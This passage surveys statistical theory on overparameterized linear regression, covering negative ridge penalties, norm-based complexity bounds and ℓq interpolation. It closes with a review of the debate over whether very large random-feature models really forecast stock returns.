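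They also fitted 2,000 random Fourier features to 64 images of handwritten digits and found that the average error was lowest at a penalty δ near −80. This average covers only the 80 of 100 training sets in which the smallest eigenvalue of XXᵀ was above 100. In the other 20, the error diverged at penalties in the range they tested, because a negative δ cancelled an eigenvalue. Averaged over all 100 sets, the error still fell until δ reached about −35.

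### The role of alignment

Wu and Xu (2020), in *On the Optimal Weighted ℓ2 Regularization in Overparameterized Linear Regression*, determine the sign of the best penalty by comparing the squared coefficients with the variances, assuming that n and p grow in a fixed ratio. If the squared coefficients tend to be larger in directions of higher variance, the target is aligned with the spectrum, and the best penalty is negative when p > n and the noise is low enough. If they tend to be smaller in those directions, the best penalty is positive even without noise. More noise always raises the best penalty, and the best penalty is never negative when p < n.

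In the long-tail design, both blocks have a total variance of 10, so their average squared coefficients are equal when each block holds half of the target's variance. Without noise, the best penalty is therefore negative if less than half of the target's variance lies in the tail and positive if more than half does. Near the halfway point, the choice of penalty hardly affects the error. For example, with 40% of the target's variance in the tail, changing δ from 0 to −2 lowers the error by less than 0.1%.

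Tsigler and Bartlett's condition for a negative optimum, described earlier, is much stricter about the tail, which in this design can hold only a fraction of 1% of the target's variance. The condition is sufficient, but they do not know whether it is necessary. Because their bounds ignore constant factors, they can establish only large gains from a negative penalty.

Their theory is informative when the gains are large. With k equal strong directions and p equal weak ones, they show that a suitable negative penalty can multiply the signal error by about n²/(kp) while the noise error stays of order k/n. For the long tail this factor is 0.1, at a penalty of about −6.8 if we set the constants to 1. The formulas based on κ agree. They show that at δ = −6.8 the signal error is a ninth of its ridgeless value and the noise error rises from 0.098σ² to 0.23σ².

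Kim and Oh (2025), in *A Ridge Too Far*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion, that negative regularisation helps when the target lies in weak directions. They study models with fewer features than cases, which have no hidden penalty. A negative penalty then enlarges coefficients beyond their unpenalised values, most of all in weak directions. With δ/n = −0.05, a coefficient on a feature of variance 1 grows by 5%, while one on a feature of variance 0.1 doubles. Their argument compares the result with a fit that already has a positive penalty. Reducing an excessive penalty does help when the target lies in weak directions, but going below zero is harder to justify. With unlimited data the unpenalised fit is already the best linear predictor, and Wu and Xu's result for p < n also suggests that a negative penalty is hard to justify here.

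### Weighting the penalty

A negative optimal δ often means that the penalty treats the directions too evenly. Wu and Xu replace δ‖θ‖² with a sum that weights the squared coefficient in each direction separately. This is equivalent to rescaling the features before an ordinary ridge fit, so the weights also affect interpolation.

For interpolation, the weights that minimise the noise error differ from those that minimise the signal error, so the choice of weights is a compromise. Weights proportional to the variances minimise the noise error because they make all directions equally strong after rescaling. In the long-tail design, they lower the noise error to 0.01σ², but the fit then captures only 1% of every coefficient. Weights inversely proportional to the expected squared coefficients minimise the signal error.

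The compromise disappears if the analyst also tunes δ. Wu and Xu prove that weights inversely proportional to the squared coefficients are then the best at every noise level and for every spectrum. After this rescaling, all coefficients have the same expected size, so no alignment remains and the best δ is never negative. For a target in the strong directions with variance 100σ², these weights exclude the tail and give an excess risk of about 0.11σ², compared with 0.34σ² for the best uniform penalty and 1.16σ² for interpolation.

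The squared coefficients are not known in advance, so Wu and Xu suggest making the weights a power of the variances and choosing the exponent by cross-validation. In their simulations, some of these choices beat ordinary ridge regression.

### Where tuned ridge clearly wins

When all features have equal variance, there are no higher-variance directions for the target to align with, so the best penalty is always positive, at δ = pσ²/r². The table compares this penalty with no penalty for n = 100 and r² = 4σ², where predicting zero has an excess risk of 4σ².

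| p | Excess risk ÷ σ², no penalty | Best δ | Excess risk ÷ σ², best δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.02 | 12.5 | 0.70 |
| 90 | 10.0 | 22.5 | 1.40 |
| 110 | 11.5 | 27.5 | 1.71 |
| 200 | 3.01 | 50 | 2.56 |
| 1,000 | 3.71 | 250 | 3.69 |

Near p = n, the tuned penalty removes about 85% of the excess risk. At p = 1,000 it barely helps, because interpolation already shrinks every coefficient by 90%. With the best penalty, the risk rises steadily with p and has no double descent peak. Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024), in *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction*, prove that, for general spectra and targets, the risk of optimally tuned ridge regression never falls as p/n rises, so adding data at fixed p never increases it.

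Weak signals also favour ridge regression. In the long-tail design, when the target's variance is a tenth of the noise variance, interpolation has an excess risk of 0.099σ², barely below the 0.1σ² from predicting zero. A penalty of 90 nearly halves that risk. Signals are usually this weak in stock-return forecasting. Ridgeless regression is the special case δ = 0 of ridge regression, so it can at best match an optimally tuned penalty. The practical argument for it is that δ = 0 is sometimes close to the optimum and avoids tuning.

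### New inputs from another distribution

All these results assume that new cases come from the same distribution as the training data. Under covariate shift, the input distribution changes but the relation between inputs and labels does not. The captured fractions stay the same because they depend only on the training distribution, but the variances that weight the coefficient errors change.

An interpolator with a long tail is vulnerable to this change because it stores the noise in directions where new cases are expected to vary little. In the long-tail design with a strong target of variance σ², the excess risk is 0.11σ². If the tail directions vary ten times as much in the new data, the formula of Simon and colleagues for the variance of each fitted coefficient gives an excess risk of 0.19σ². If they vary a hundred times as much, it gives 1.02σ². A penalty of 20 would have reduced the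 last figure to 0.23σ². On inputs like the training data, however, the same penalty raises the excess risk from 0.109σ² to 0.125σ², so cross-validation would have selected no penalty.

Patil and colleagues determine the sign of the best penalty under such shifts, for p and n in a fixed ratio and without assuming a linear model. When p is less than n, the best penalty stays positive under covariate shift. When p exceeds n and new inputs vary equally in all directions, it is also positive, even for a target whose best penalty was negative on the training distribution. It can instead become negative when the training features have equal variance and the new inputs vary mainly along the target. Interpolation shrinks every coefficient, and a negative penalty can help by undoing some of that shrinkage, because noise in the other directions now has little effect on predictions.

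Under regression shift, the relation between the features and the response changes, and a negative penalty can be best even when p is less than n. Suppose the squares of a single feature sum to 100 over the training cases, and its slope is 1 in the training data, with almost no noise, but 2 in the new data. Ridge regression estimates the slope as 100/(100 + δ), which equals 2 at δ = −50. An analyst would have no reason to choose this penalty from the training data alone. If the slope had instead fallen to 0.5, the best penalty would have been +100.

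## The size of the solution as a measure of complexity

Ridge regression and minimum-norm interpolation both favour small coefficients, which suggests measuring complexity by the length of the coefficient vector instead of the number of its entries. Peter Bartlett argued in a 1998 paper that the size of a neural network's weights matters more than their number. According to *Failures of model-dependent generalization bounds for least-norm interpolation* (Bartlett and Long, 2020), the 1998 results depend on limits on the sum of the absolute values of the weights.

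For a linear model, the argument takes a few lines. Consider all coefficient vectors of length at most B, give each training case a random sign s_i, and ask how large the average of s_i x_iᵀθ can become. The best θ points along Σ s_i x_i, so the maximum is B‖Σ s_i x_i‖/n. The signs are independent, so the squared length of this sum averages n E‖x‖², and the average maximum is at most

B √(E‖x‖²/n).

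This average maximum is the Rademacher complexity of the class, which measures how well the class can fit pure noise. The bound depends on the number of features p only through the total variance E‖x‖², which is the sum of the eigenvalues. With B = 1, a total variance of 1 and n = 100, the bound is 0.1 whether there is one feature or a million.

The squared norm of the solution can measure complexity only when multiplied by the scale of the features, E‖x‖². Copying every feature m times leaves the predictions unchanged but divides the squared norm by m and multiplies E‖x‖² by m, so their product stays the same.

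### The norm along the double descent curve

For equal-variance Gaussian features and p > n, the two parts of the minimum-norm fit have average squared lengths that follow from the double descent calculation: r²n/p for the captured signal and σ²n/(p − n − 1) for the fitted noise. The cross term averages zero because the noise has mean zero. Therefore

expected squared norm = r² n/p + σ² n/(p − n − 1).

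Below the threshold, least squares recovers θ* apart from noise, and the expected squared norm is r² + σ²p/(n − p − 1). Like the test error, the norm peaks at p = n and then falls. The table uses n = 100 and r² = 4σ².

| p | Squared norm ÷ σ² | Excess risk ÷ σ² |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.02 | 1.02 |
| 90 | 14.0 | 10.0 |
| 110 | 14.7 | 11.5 |
| 200 | 3.01 | 3.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.51 | 3.71 |
| No limit | 0 | 4 |

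Fitted noise adds the same amount to the norm and excess-risk columns. Beyond the threshold, the norm also includes the part of θ* that the fit captures, whereas the excess risk includes the part it misses. A small norm can therefore mean that the fit contains little noise, that it captures little of θ*, or both, as at p = 1,000.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Re-examining Double Descent and Scaling Laws under Norm-based Capacity via Deterministic Equivalence*, put the squared norm N on the horizontal axis in place of p. Writing R for the excess risk, they obtain in large samples:

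- for p < n, R = N − r²;
- for p > n, R = √((N − r² + σ²)² + 4r²σ²) − σ².

The peak disappears from the plot because p = n now lies infinitely far to the right. As p grows, the curve runs out along a straight line and comes back along a hyperbola. The lowest point of the hyperbola is at N = r² − σ², which is 3σ² in the example and corresponds to p = 200. If r² is below σ², the hyperbola has no falling part, and the best interpolator is the one closest to zero. (The introduction of the paper places the hyperbola below the threshold, but its own corollary places it above.)

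Two fits with the same norm can still have different risks. Wang and colleagues conclude that the fit with more parameters than cases is always better. Their experiments with random features support this, but under their formulas for equal-variance features, the fit with fewer parameters than cases has the lower risk. With r² = 4σ² and N = 14σ², its excess risk is 10σ², compared with 10.7σ² for the fit with more parameters than cases.

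With random features and p > n, both N and R equal a constant plus a multiple of n/(p − n), so as p grows they fall together along a straight line whose slope is the effective ridge κ of the full kernel. For the long-tail design with n = 100 and a strong target of variance σ², increasing the number of random features from 110 to 1,100 lowers N from 111σ² to 11σ² and the excess risk from 11σ² to 0.22σ².

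An explicit penalty can reverse the relation. With equal variances and the best ridge penalty, δ = pσ²/r², Wang and colleagues find that R = r² − N, so a longer coefficient vector goes with better prediction. The norm therefore measures complexity only relative to a particular fitting rule.

Their finite-sample theorem for linear regression assumes that the features are well behaved, that the eigenvalues and coefficients follow power laws, and that the penalty is not too close to zero. Under these assumptions, the relative error is of order 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors. They prove only large-sample limits for interpolation, and their finite-sample result for random features covers only the noise part of the norm. They prefer the norm to df₂ and to the effective-parameter measure because it reflects the target, but they do not claim it is the best measure of capacity.

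### Why bounds over all small-norm predictors fail

A curve of risk against norm describes one estimator on one kind of problem. A guarantee has to bound the test error of a fit in terms of its norm. The usual method is uniform convergence, which shows that training and test error are close for every predictor in a class at once, and so for the fitted predictor if it belongs to the class.

Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro (2020), in *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning*, tried this on an extreme version of the long-tail design. The target depends only on a fixed number of strong features, and the number of weak features goes to infinity with their total variance held at T. If T grows more slowly than n, the excess risk of minimum-norm interpolation goes to zero. The weak features must reproduce noise of squared length nσ², so the squared norm of the fit is about nσ²/T when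 T is large. Substituting this for B² in the Rademacher bound gives σ however large n is, so a class big enough to contain the interpolator can evidently fit pure noise at any sample size.

Zhou and colleagues show that the largest gap between training and test error within this norm ball grows without limit, at a rate of √(n/T), so a better proof would not remove the problem. The gap grows because the squared norm grows like n/T, while the error in the estimated covariance shrinks only like √(T/n).

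In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) go further and restrict the class to the predictors that gradient descent produces. In their examples of linear classifiers and neural networks, every predictor in this class has a test error below some small ε, yet uniform convergence over the class cannot guarantee an error below 1 − ε.

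Zhou and colleagues adapt the construction to regression. Suppose we flip the sign of every weak feature in a training set. The new set is as likely as the old one, and its interpolator predicts new cases equally well. But on the old training set, the weak features reproduce the noise with the wrong sign, so the errors are twice the noise and their mean square is 4σ². Since the test error is close to σ², the gap between the two is 3σ², whereas a proof that interpolation is harmless needs a gap of σ².

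This argument depends on requiring training error and error on new cases to be close in both directions. The predictor that breaks the bound has a high error on a training set it was not fitted to and a low error on new cases, which is harmless. Zhou and colleagues raise this objection, as do Bartlett and Long. It has limited practical force, because existing proofs of uniform convergence essentially bound the gap in both directions. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) adds that uniform convergence may still work when gradient descent includes an explicit penalty such as weight decay.

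Bartlett and Long therefore consider only upper bounds on the excess risk, and allow any method of proof. They assume that the bound depends only on the fitted predictor, n and the confidence level, holds for a broad class of sub-Gaussian distributions, and does not worsen quickly as n grows. They construct problems with Gaussian features where the excess risk of the minimum-norm fit is, with high probability, at most a constant times 1/√n. Yet for most sample sizes, any bound that meets their assumptions exceeds a fixed constant at least half the time.

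The proof compares two populations. In one, the inputs have a continuous distribution, so none repeats and interpolation is harmless. The other is a finite list of inputs whose length is a constant times n, so new cases often repeat an input that appears once in the training set, and the interpolator returns that input's noisy training label. In a random sample of 100 cases drawn with replacement from a list of 100, about 37% of the list appears exactly once, which alone adds about 0.37σ² to the excess risk. Bartlett and Long merge repeated inputs, average their labels and adjust the noise in the continuous population to match. The fitted predictors then have the same distribution in both populations, so a bound that is large enough for the finite list is too large for the continuous population.

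### Bounds for interpolators only

Zhou and colleagues make uniform convergence work by requiring the bound to hold only for predictors that have a small norm and fit the given training set exactly. Bounds of this type have long been standard for data without noise. In the extreme long-tail design, the worst test error among interpolators whose norm is at most α times the minimum tends to α²σ². An interpolator whose norm is 10% above the minimum therefore has a test error of at most 1.21σ² in the limit.

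The factor α² comes from the null space. An interpolator that is longer than the minimum-norm fit differs from it by a vector that changes no training prediction. A strong part of this vector with squared length 1 needs a weak part of squared length about n/T to cancel it on the training data, so the vector can add at most about T/n to the test error per unit of its squared length. The available squared length is (α² − 1)nσ²/T, so the vector can add at most about (α² − 1)σ² to the σ² of the minimum-norm fit.

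Constants matter more here than in most learning theory because the bound must approach σ² exactly. An earlier general result, which also used the training error, had a leading factor of 200,000 log³ n, or about 66 million at n = 1,000.

Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, prove a sharp version for Gaussian features with any covariance. Remove k strong directions, with k much smaller than n, and let T_k be the variance of the tail, as before. With high probability, every interpolator of length at most B has a test error of at most about B²T_k/n. They also show that the minimum-norm fit has length at most about ‖θ*‖ + σ√(n/T_k) when the effective ranks of the tail are large. Together these give

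test error ≤ about (σ + ‖θ*‖√(T_k/n))².

The right side tends to σ² under slightly weaker conditions than those of Bartlett and colleagues for benign overfitting.

This does not contradict the impossibility theorem, because Koehler and colleagues rely on the training error being zero. When an input repeats with different labels, no function can fit both, so the finite list produces a positive training error and the continuous population does not. A bound that depends only on the predictor, n and the confidence level cannot reflect this difference. Koehler and colleagues also assume Gaussian features, which rules out the finite list. They bound the total test error, so one must know σ² to obtain the excess risk.

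The bound is weak as a numerical guarantee. In the long-tail design with n = 100 and ‖θ*‖ = σ, the expression above gives 1.73σ², while the test error is 1.11σ². The full theorem also has correction terms, one of which is √(k/n) times a constant of up to 66. These terms must stay below 1, so if the constant is 66, ten strong directions require more than 40,000 cases.

Equal-variance features have no strong directions to remove, so the bound is the squared norm times p/n, which averages r² + σ²p/(p − n − 1). This average always exceeds r² + σ², the test error of predicting zero, so the bound can never show that such an interpolator has learned anything. With n = 100, p = 200 and r² = 4σ², the bound is 6.0σ², compared with an actual test error of 4.0σ² and an error of 5σ² from predicting zero. The excess over the actual error is almost exactly r²n/p, the signal that the fit has captured. Formally,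 B must also be at least ‖θ*‖, which weakens the guarantee further.

Low norm and exact fit together explain harmless interpolation in large Gaussian samples. But whether the norm counts as low depends on its size relative to T_k, so the spectrum is still part of the explanation.

### Description length

Another tradition measures complexity by the length of the message needed to send the labels to someone who already has the inputs. *Revisiting minimum description length complexity in overparameterized models* (Dwivedi, 2020) defines such a measure, MDL-COMP, by optimising over codes based on ridge estimators.

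For Gaussian noise, we can calculate such an optimum directly. Let s_j be the nonzero eigenvalues of XXᵀ, and let w_j be the component of θ* along the matching direction in feature space. Suppose the code treats w_j as a Gaussian variable of variance τ_j, which corresponds to a ridge penalty of σ²/τ_j in that direction. Compared with a code that uses the true θ*, the message is longer on average by

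½ Σ [log(1 + s_jτ_j/σ²) + (σ² + s_jw_j²)/(σ² + s_jτ_j) − 1].

The best choice is τ_j = w_j², and the extra length per training case is then

(1/2n) Σ log(1 + s_jw_j²/σ²).

The sum has at most min(n, p) terms. It depends on the singular values of the data and on the signal-to-noise ratio, which is how Dwivedi characterises MDL-COMP.

For Gaussian features, Dwivedi finds that MDL-COMP grows in proportion to p when p is below n, but only like log p when p is above n. This is because the s_j are close to n when p is small and close to p when p is large. If every w_j² equals σ² and n = 100, the extra length is about 0.23 with 10 features and 0.46 with 20, but it rises only from 3.5 to 4.6 between 1,000 and 10,000 features. The logarithmic growth occurs because each added feature makes the target stronger. If r² stays fixed instead, s_jw_j² stays near r² and the measure levels off.

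MDL-COMP has no peak at p = n because it describes the best-tuned ridge fit rather than the minimum-norm one. Dwivedi suggests that double descent may result from a poor choice of estimator, which agrees with the results on tuned ridge regression. Dwivedi also proves that MDL-COMP is an upper bound on the mean squared error at the training inputs. This fixed-X guarantee can't distinguish interpolators that differ only at new inputs.

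### Minimising another norm

Gradient descent from zero minimises the Euclidean norm, but other training methods favour other norms. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* notes that the optimiser Adam selects, in some settings, the exact fit whose largest absolute coefficient is smallest. The ℓ_q norm, (Σ|θ_j|^q)^(1/q), is the Euclidean norm for q = 2, the sum of absolute coefficients for q = 1 and the largest absolute coefficient as q tends to infinity.

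Koehler and colleagues extend their theorem to any norm. The Euclidean bound uses √T_k, which is roughly the length of a typical tail vector. The general bound replaces it with the average dual norm of the tail vector, where the dual norm of x is the largest value of xᵀθ over all θ of norm 1. The effective ranks change in the same way and must again be much larger than n.

For the ℓ₁ norm, the dual norm is the largest absolute entry, so with m Gaussian tail features of equal variance, the effective rank is only about 2 log m. For the effective rank to be far above n = 100, m would have to be far above e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹. No real dataset meets this condition. Koehler and colleagues believe their result was the first proof that ℓ₁ interpolation can be harmless with Gaussian features and noisy labels.

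Wang, Donhauser and Yang proved a sharper result in 2022, disproving a conjecture that ℓ₁ interpolation always fails with noisy Gaussian data. When the features have equal variance and the target depends on few of them, the excess risk of ℓ₁ interpolation is about σ²/log(p/n). *Minimum Norm Interpolation via The Local Theory of Banach Spaces* (Kur and Pathak, 2026) recovers this rate from the geometry of random polytopes. With n = 100, p = 10,000 and a target that depends on one feature and has variance 4σ², the rate gives about 0.22σ², while the Euclidean interpolator has an excess risk of 3.97σ². The ℓ₁ fit keeps the signal, which the Euclidean fit spreads over all the features. But the ℓ₁ fit's error from noise falls very slowly as p/n grows, and would still be about 0.07σ² with a million features per case.

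Values of q slightly above 1 can do better than either. *Benign Overfitting Property of the Minimum ℓ_q-norm Interpolant Estimator in Regression Problem* (Adamczak, Lecué and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier work by Donhauser, Ruggeri and others on targets that depend on a single feature. With p = n², the error from the missed signal shrinks like n^(3q−4), so a smaller q helps, but the known bound on the noise error gets worse as q approaches 1. When q is near the best balance between these two errors, the excess risk falls almost like σ²/n, compared with σ²/log n for ℓ₁. The norm that best matches a sparse target is therefore not the best norm for interpolating noisy labels.

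Most of these proofs require Gaussian features. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* instead allows independent sub-Gaussian features for every q above 1. For q between 1 and 2, its result requires the number of equal-variance tail features to be much larger than n^(q′/2), where q′ = q/(q − 1). At n = 100, this threshold is 100 for q = 2, 1,000 for q = 1.5 and 10¹¹ for q = 1.1. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since the fast rates for p = n² hold even when it fails.

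Adamczak and colleagues also allow heavier-tailed noise and features. For q up to 2, they require four moments for the noise and slightly more than 2q′ for each feature, so slightly more than 4 at q = 2 and 22 at q = 1.1. They use uniform convergence only for the strong directions, where the fit estimates the target, and a separate geometric argument for the weaker directions, where the fit absorbs noise. At q = 2, their conditions reduce to the known ones based on R_k.

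At q = 1, results for Gaussian features do not carry over to other distributions in general. The counterexample in *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* has one strong feature and many weak ones, all of them random signs. With more than 2n·2ⁿ features, the columns of X are likely to include every pattern of n signs. Any vector of residuals is then a weighted average of sign patterns, scaled by its largest absolute entry. The ℓ₁ norm needed to fit the residuals is therefore proportional to the largest one, whereas with Gaussian features it is nearly proportional to their Euclidean length. The minimum-norm solution thus has the strong coefficient that minimises the largest residual, and a single extreme noise value can change that coefficient substantially.

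For a suitable noise distribution, the excess risk is at least σ²(log n)/9 with probability at least 1/5, so it grows with n. At n = 20, the theorem requires about 42 million features, and the lower bound on the excess risk is 0.33σ². Gaussian features with the same variances would be harmless if there were enough of them.

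## A disputed case: forecasting stock returns

Monthly stock returns are so noisy that, according to *Limits To (Machine) Learning*, the best machine-learning models explain only 1–2% of their variance on new data. The usual advice is therefore to use few predictors and decades of data. *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction* (Malamud, Kelly and Zhou, 2024) concluded instead that models with more parameters than observations forecast the US market better than simple ones. Some of its models were trained on a single year of data. Economists now disagree about whether this success comes from the number of parameters, from the implicit penalty in the fit, or from a pattern in past returns that the forecasts follow without the model having learned it.

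### Twelve thousand features and twelve months

The original study forecasts the monthly return of the US stock market from 1926 to 2020. It starts with 15 predictors, including the dividend-price ratio, interest rates, inflation and last month's return, and turns them into up to 12,000 random Fourier features. Each month, it fits a ridge regression without an intercept to the previous 12 months, with penalties from almost zero to large. The ratio p/n therefore reaches 1,000. The amount invested in the market is proportional to the forecast, and a negative forecast is a bet against the market.

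The measure of success is the Sharpe ratio, the strategy's average return divided by its standard deviation. Kelly's *The Virtue of Complexity* reports a Sharpe ratio of about 0.4 a year for the largest models. Most of this is alpha, the part of the average return that holding the market does not explain. Its t-statistic is 2.9, and values above about 2 count as significant. Volatility peaks near p = n, and beyond that the Sharpe ratio rises with p/n. Kelly reports similar patterns for foreign shares, bonds, commodities and currencies, and advises analysts to "use the largest P you can compute", but warns against adding arbitrary predictors.

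The theory behind this advice lets n and p grow in a fixed ratio and assumes that the signal is spread evenly, on average, over a fixed set of features. A small model leaves out most of the signal. Adding features recovers more of it, and the minimum-norm rule limits the variance. Yang (2025), in *Virtue of Complexity*, points out that the Sharpe ratio rises only because the smaller models omit relevant features, and that it tends to fall with p/n when the model contains them all. As in Belkin, Hsu and Xu's example, the advice depends on not knowing which features matter. This assumption is more reasonable here than in most regressions because random Fourier features have no natural order.

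The Sharpe ratio does not depend on the scale of the forecasts, because halving every forecast halves both the average return and its standard deviation. A forecast can therefore have a larger squared error than predicting zero and still earn money. For the same reason, uniform shrinkage towards zero, which explains much of the second descent in squared error, cannot by itself raise the Sharpe ratio.

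### A weighted average of past returns

Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, explains the strategy's profits without assuming that the model learns from the training returns. The minimum-norm forecast is a weighted sum of the 12 returns in the training window, with weights that depend only on the predictors. With 12,000 random features, the inner products between feature vectors are close to a Gaussian kernel of the 15 original predictors, exp(−2‖x − x′‖²). The weights therefore depend on how similar the current predictors are to those of each earlier month in the window. Nagel replaced the features with this kernel and corrected for the way the original study rescales features within each window. The correlation with the original results was 0.93 for the forecasts and 0.99 for the weights on the latest return.

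Most of the predictors change slowly, so the most similar month is usually the latest one. Suppose the predictors take independent random steps, so that the squared distance between two months is proportional to the time between them. If neighbouring months have similarity q, months k apart have similarity q^k. The fit then puts a weight of exactly q on the latest return and zero on all the others, so the forecast is q times last month's return. This multiplier shrinks as the predictors become more volatile, from 0.37 with a squared monthly step of 0.5 to 0.14 with a squared step of 1.

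In the actual data, the latest return gets the most weight on average, though older returns also get some. The strategy therefore follows momentum, buying after the market has risen. It also takes smaller positions when the predictors are volatile. Nagel imitates it with a rule that gives the past 12 returns weights proportional to 12, 11, 10, down to 1, then divides the total by the average variance of the predictors in the window. After controlling for this rule as well as the market, the random-feature strategy keeps only about a third of its alpha, and the t-statistic falls from 2.4 to 0.9. Almost all the gains of both strategies came before the 1970s.

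In every ridge regression, including those that learn well, the weights are independent of the returns, so this independence doesn't show that nothing is learned. With decades of data, months similar to the present one would be scattered through the sample, and their average return would be evidence of what usually follows such conditions. In a 12-month window, the similar months are mostly the recent ones.

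### Altering the returns or the predictors

Nagel tested this explanation by changing the data in two ways. The table gives yearly information ratios (alpha divided by the risk that remains after removing market exposure), with t-statistics in brackets.

| Data | Random features | Kernel | Simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.255 (2.4) | 0.306 (2.9) | 0.388 (3.7) |
| Returns altered to reverse | −0.193 (−1.8) | −0.185 (−1.8) | −0.432 (−4.1) |
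| Predictors with random signs | 0.228 (2.2) | 0.278 (2.6) | 0.388 (3.7) |

Nagel created reversals by adding random shocks to the returns, with each shock partly reversing over the following two months. A method that learned from the training returns should have stopped following momentum, but the random-feature strategy continued and lost money. As 양 reports, Kelly and Malamud reply that changing only the returns breaks their connection with the predictors, so a model naturally fails to find a pattern. That would explain why a strategy earns nothing, but not why it tends to bet in the wrong direction. Last month's return is also one of the 15 predictors. The random-feature result is just short of conventional significance, so the evidence of losses is weaker than the evidence that the profits disappeared.

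For the other test, Nagel fitted an autoregression to each predictor, so that next month's value depends on this month's value plus a surprise, then randomly flipped the signs of the surprises and rebuilt the predictors from them. This preserves the predictors' persistence and the timing of volatile periods, but destroys any linear relation between the surprises and returns and any relation that depends on the product of two predictors' surprises. With the rebuilt predictors, the information ratio fell only from 0.255 to 0.228.

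Kelly and Malamud ran a similar test and got the opposite result. They report that their artificial predictors preserved the persistence and covariances of the real ones but had no relation to returns, and that the forecasting power disappeared. Nagel objects that these predictors had constant volatility, which removes the changes in position size that made the strategy profitable. The two results are compatible if the predictors are useful because they capture the timing of volatile periods. That timing may contain real information about returns, which Nagel's test does not rule out. But the fit reduces its positions in volatile periods whether or not the training returns show that this is profitable.

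### How much a year of data can teach

Nagel also calculates how much the model could learn if the original theory's assumptions held. In this calculation, the features have equal variance, the model includes all of them, and they predict a sixth of the variance of returns, far more than anyone has achieved. An investor who knew the true coefficients would have a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.38. A minimum-norm model fit to 12 months of data with 12,000 features would have a monthly ratio of only 0.005, or 0.017 a year. Even if the returns contained no noise, its annual ratio would be about 0.10, because the training data span 12 of the 12,000 dimensions and so capture on average a thousandth of the signal.

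This calculation is less decisive than it looks because it spreads the signal evenly over features of equal variance. Suppose instead that one known feature predicts 2% of the variance of monthly returns. A regression on that feature alone, with 12 months of data, has a noise error of 0.1σ², about five times the size of the signal, but its Sharpe ratio would still be about 0.2 a year. A kernel whose strongest direction matched the target could therefore do much better than Nagel's figure for 12,000 features. However, Nagel points out that persistent predictors barely move within a year, which makes their effects harder to estimate than those of the independent draws in both calculations.

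The length of the training window gives more direct evidence. A method that learns should improve with more data, but the market-timing strategy does better with 12 months than with longer windows. Nagel finds that with 60 and 120 months of data, the strategy still resembles the simple momentum rule. Fallahgoul (2025), using bounds from information theory, likewise concludes that a model cannot learn complex relationships from samples this small.

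### Effective complexity in the reply

In *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity* (2025, revised in November), Kelly and Malamud reply that the criticisms have little bearing on the original theory or findings. They distinguish nominal from effective complexity and discuss implicit regularisation, limits to learning and the benefits of combining models. The general distinction is sound, but how far it answers the critics depends on the definition of effective complexity.

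An objection by Buncic (2025) shows why the definition of complexity matters. The original study measures performance separately for each random draw of the features and then averages the results. Buncic averages the forecasts across draws before measuring performance, and the advantage of larger models disappears. Nagel reports that Kelly and Malamud respond that averaging many small models effectively builds a complex one.

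The average can represent a wider range of functions than any one model in it, because it draws on the features of all of them. But averaging does not add to Efron's degrees of freedom. For a linear model, these are the trace of the matrix that turns training labels into fitted values, and the trace of an average of matrices is the average of their traces. An average of a thousand regressions with six independent features each therefore has six degrees of freedom, just as each regression does. The effective-parameter measure nV is also no higher for the average than its mean over the separate models, because averaging weight vectors never makes their mean squared length larger. Averaging adds no complexity by either measure, so Kelly and Malamud's answer to Buncic needs a definition of complexity based on what the model can represent.

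Averaging forecasts and adding features also both reduce the noise from the random draw of features. In Bach's model of random projections, the draw adds a noise error of σ²n/(p − n). For n = 12, this is 0.11σ² with 120 features, 0.01σ² with 1,200 and 0.001σ² with 12,000. At least part of the rise in performance with p/n therefore probably comes from the fit converging to a fixed kernel forecast. Averaging many draws of a smaller model also removes this noise. In the earlier example with equal kernel eigenvalues, the average forecast from models with 50 features and no penalty is half the full kernel forecast, so both have the same Sharpe ratio.

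Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction*, use Efron's degrees of freedom to argue that p is a misleading measure of complexity. They add 1 for an intercept and write z for the penalty per observation, or δ/n, which gives

df = 1 + Σ d_j/(d_j + z),

where the d_j are the eigenvalues of the sample covariance of the features. They state that this approaches p + 1 as z goes to zero. That is correct for least squares with linearly independent features and enough observations, but not for the models in this dispute. After subtracting means, 12 months of data can have at most 11 nonzero eigenvalues, however many features there are. Each of these contributes a term that tends to 1, while every zero eigenvalue contributes nothing at any positive penalty. The limit is therefore 11 + 1 = 12, the number of months, and not 12,001. Nagel gives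 the same total.

The correction supports their argument because it limits the degrees of freedom to between 1 and 12. It also shows that the penalty z = 1,000, used in some of their strongest results, is more moderate than its size suggests, although it still greatly reduces flexibility. In a 12-month sample, 12,000 standardised features have a total variance of about 11,000, so the 11 nonzero eigenvalues average about 1,000. With this penalty, the model has at most about 6.5 degrees of freedom, which it reaches when these eigenvalues are equal.

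### The missing intercept

The original regressions have no intercept and don't subtract the means of the returns or features. According to Guo and colleagues, Kelly and Malamud argue that this is justified because the average monthly return is close to zero, at 0.007. But the regressions use returns divided by their recent volatility, and these scaled returns average 0.16, with a t-statistic of 5. The square of 0.16 is about 0.026, so the omitted average is roughly as important as all the variation the best forecasting models explain.

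Features that hardly change within a year can act as an intercept and capture the average return. Guo and colleagues tested this by changing how they centred the data. The table shows their results for 1931–2020 with 12,000 features, 12 months of data and no penalty.

| Strategy | Sharpe ratio | Correlation with historical average | t-statistic of alpha | t-statistic after controlling for historical average |
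|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intercept, original features | 0.40 | 0.38 | 2.96 | 1.88 |
| No intercept, centred features | 0.18 | 0.07 | 1.67 | 1.45 |
| With intercept | 0.45 | 0.86 | 3.18 | 1.46 |
| Historical average | 0.43 | – | 2.70 | – |
| Holding the market | 0.51 | – | – | – |

The historical-average strategy uses the average return of the past 12 months as its forecast. Centring the features without adding an intercept prevents the model from reproducing this average, and the Sharpe ratio falls by more than half. Adding the intercept restores performance, but the strategy then largely follows the historical average. From 1975 to 2020, neither the historical average nor any of the three random-feature versions has a significant alpha.

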